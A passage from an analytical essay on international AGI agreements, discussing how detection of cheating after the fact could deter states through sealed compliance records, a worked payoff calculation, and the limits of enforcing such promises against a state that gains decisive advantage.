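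The models also treat late detection differently from the way a treaty might. In Gan's game, detecting a cheater after it has caught up changes nothing. RAND recommends tying what states get after AGI to how they behaved before it, and expects that such measures may be the only deterrent left once AGI seems imminent. For example, an agreement could share access to advanced AI, or the income from it, only among states whose records showed that they had complied. Inspectors could then open sealed records years later, and a state found to have cheated could still lose its share.

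In the payoffs above, breaking out is worth 0.7 more than complying. If a successful cheater expected to lose more than 0.7 afterwards, timely detection would not be needed. If there were only a 50% chance that the cheating was eventually discovered from the records, the loss upon discovery would have to be more than 1.4, or about a third of the value of full control.

Such a promise depends on the other states' ability to enforce it. A cheater that still needed foreign markets, materials or chip factories would have something to lose, but one with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the agreement and take what it had been denied. The states would also have to write the terms before they knew who would be ahead, since a government about to win has little reason to promise others a share. For a related reason, RAND advises developing these measures early, while AGI still looks distant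 and states can punish a rival that refuses to set them up.
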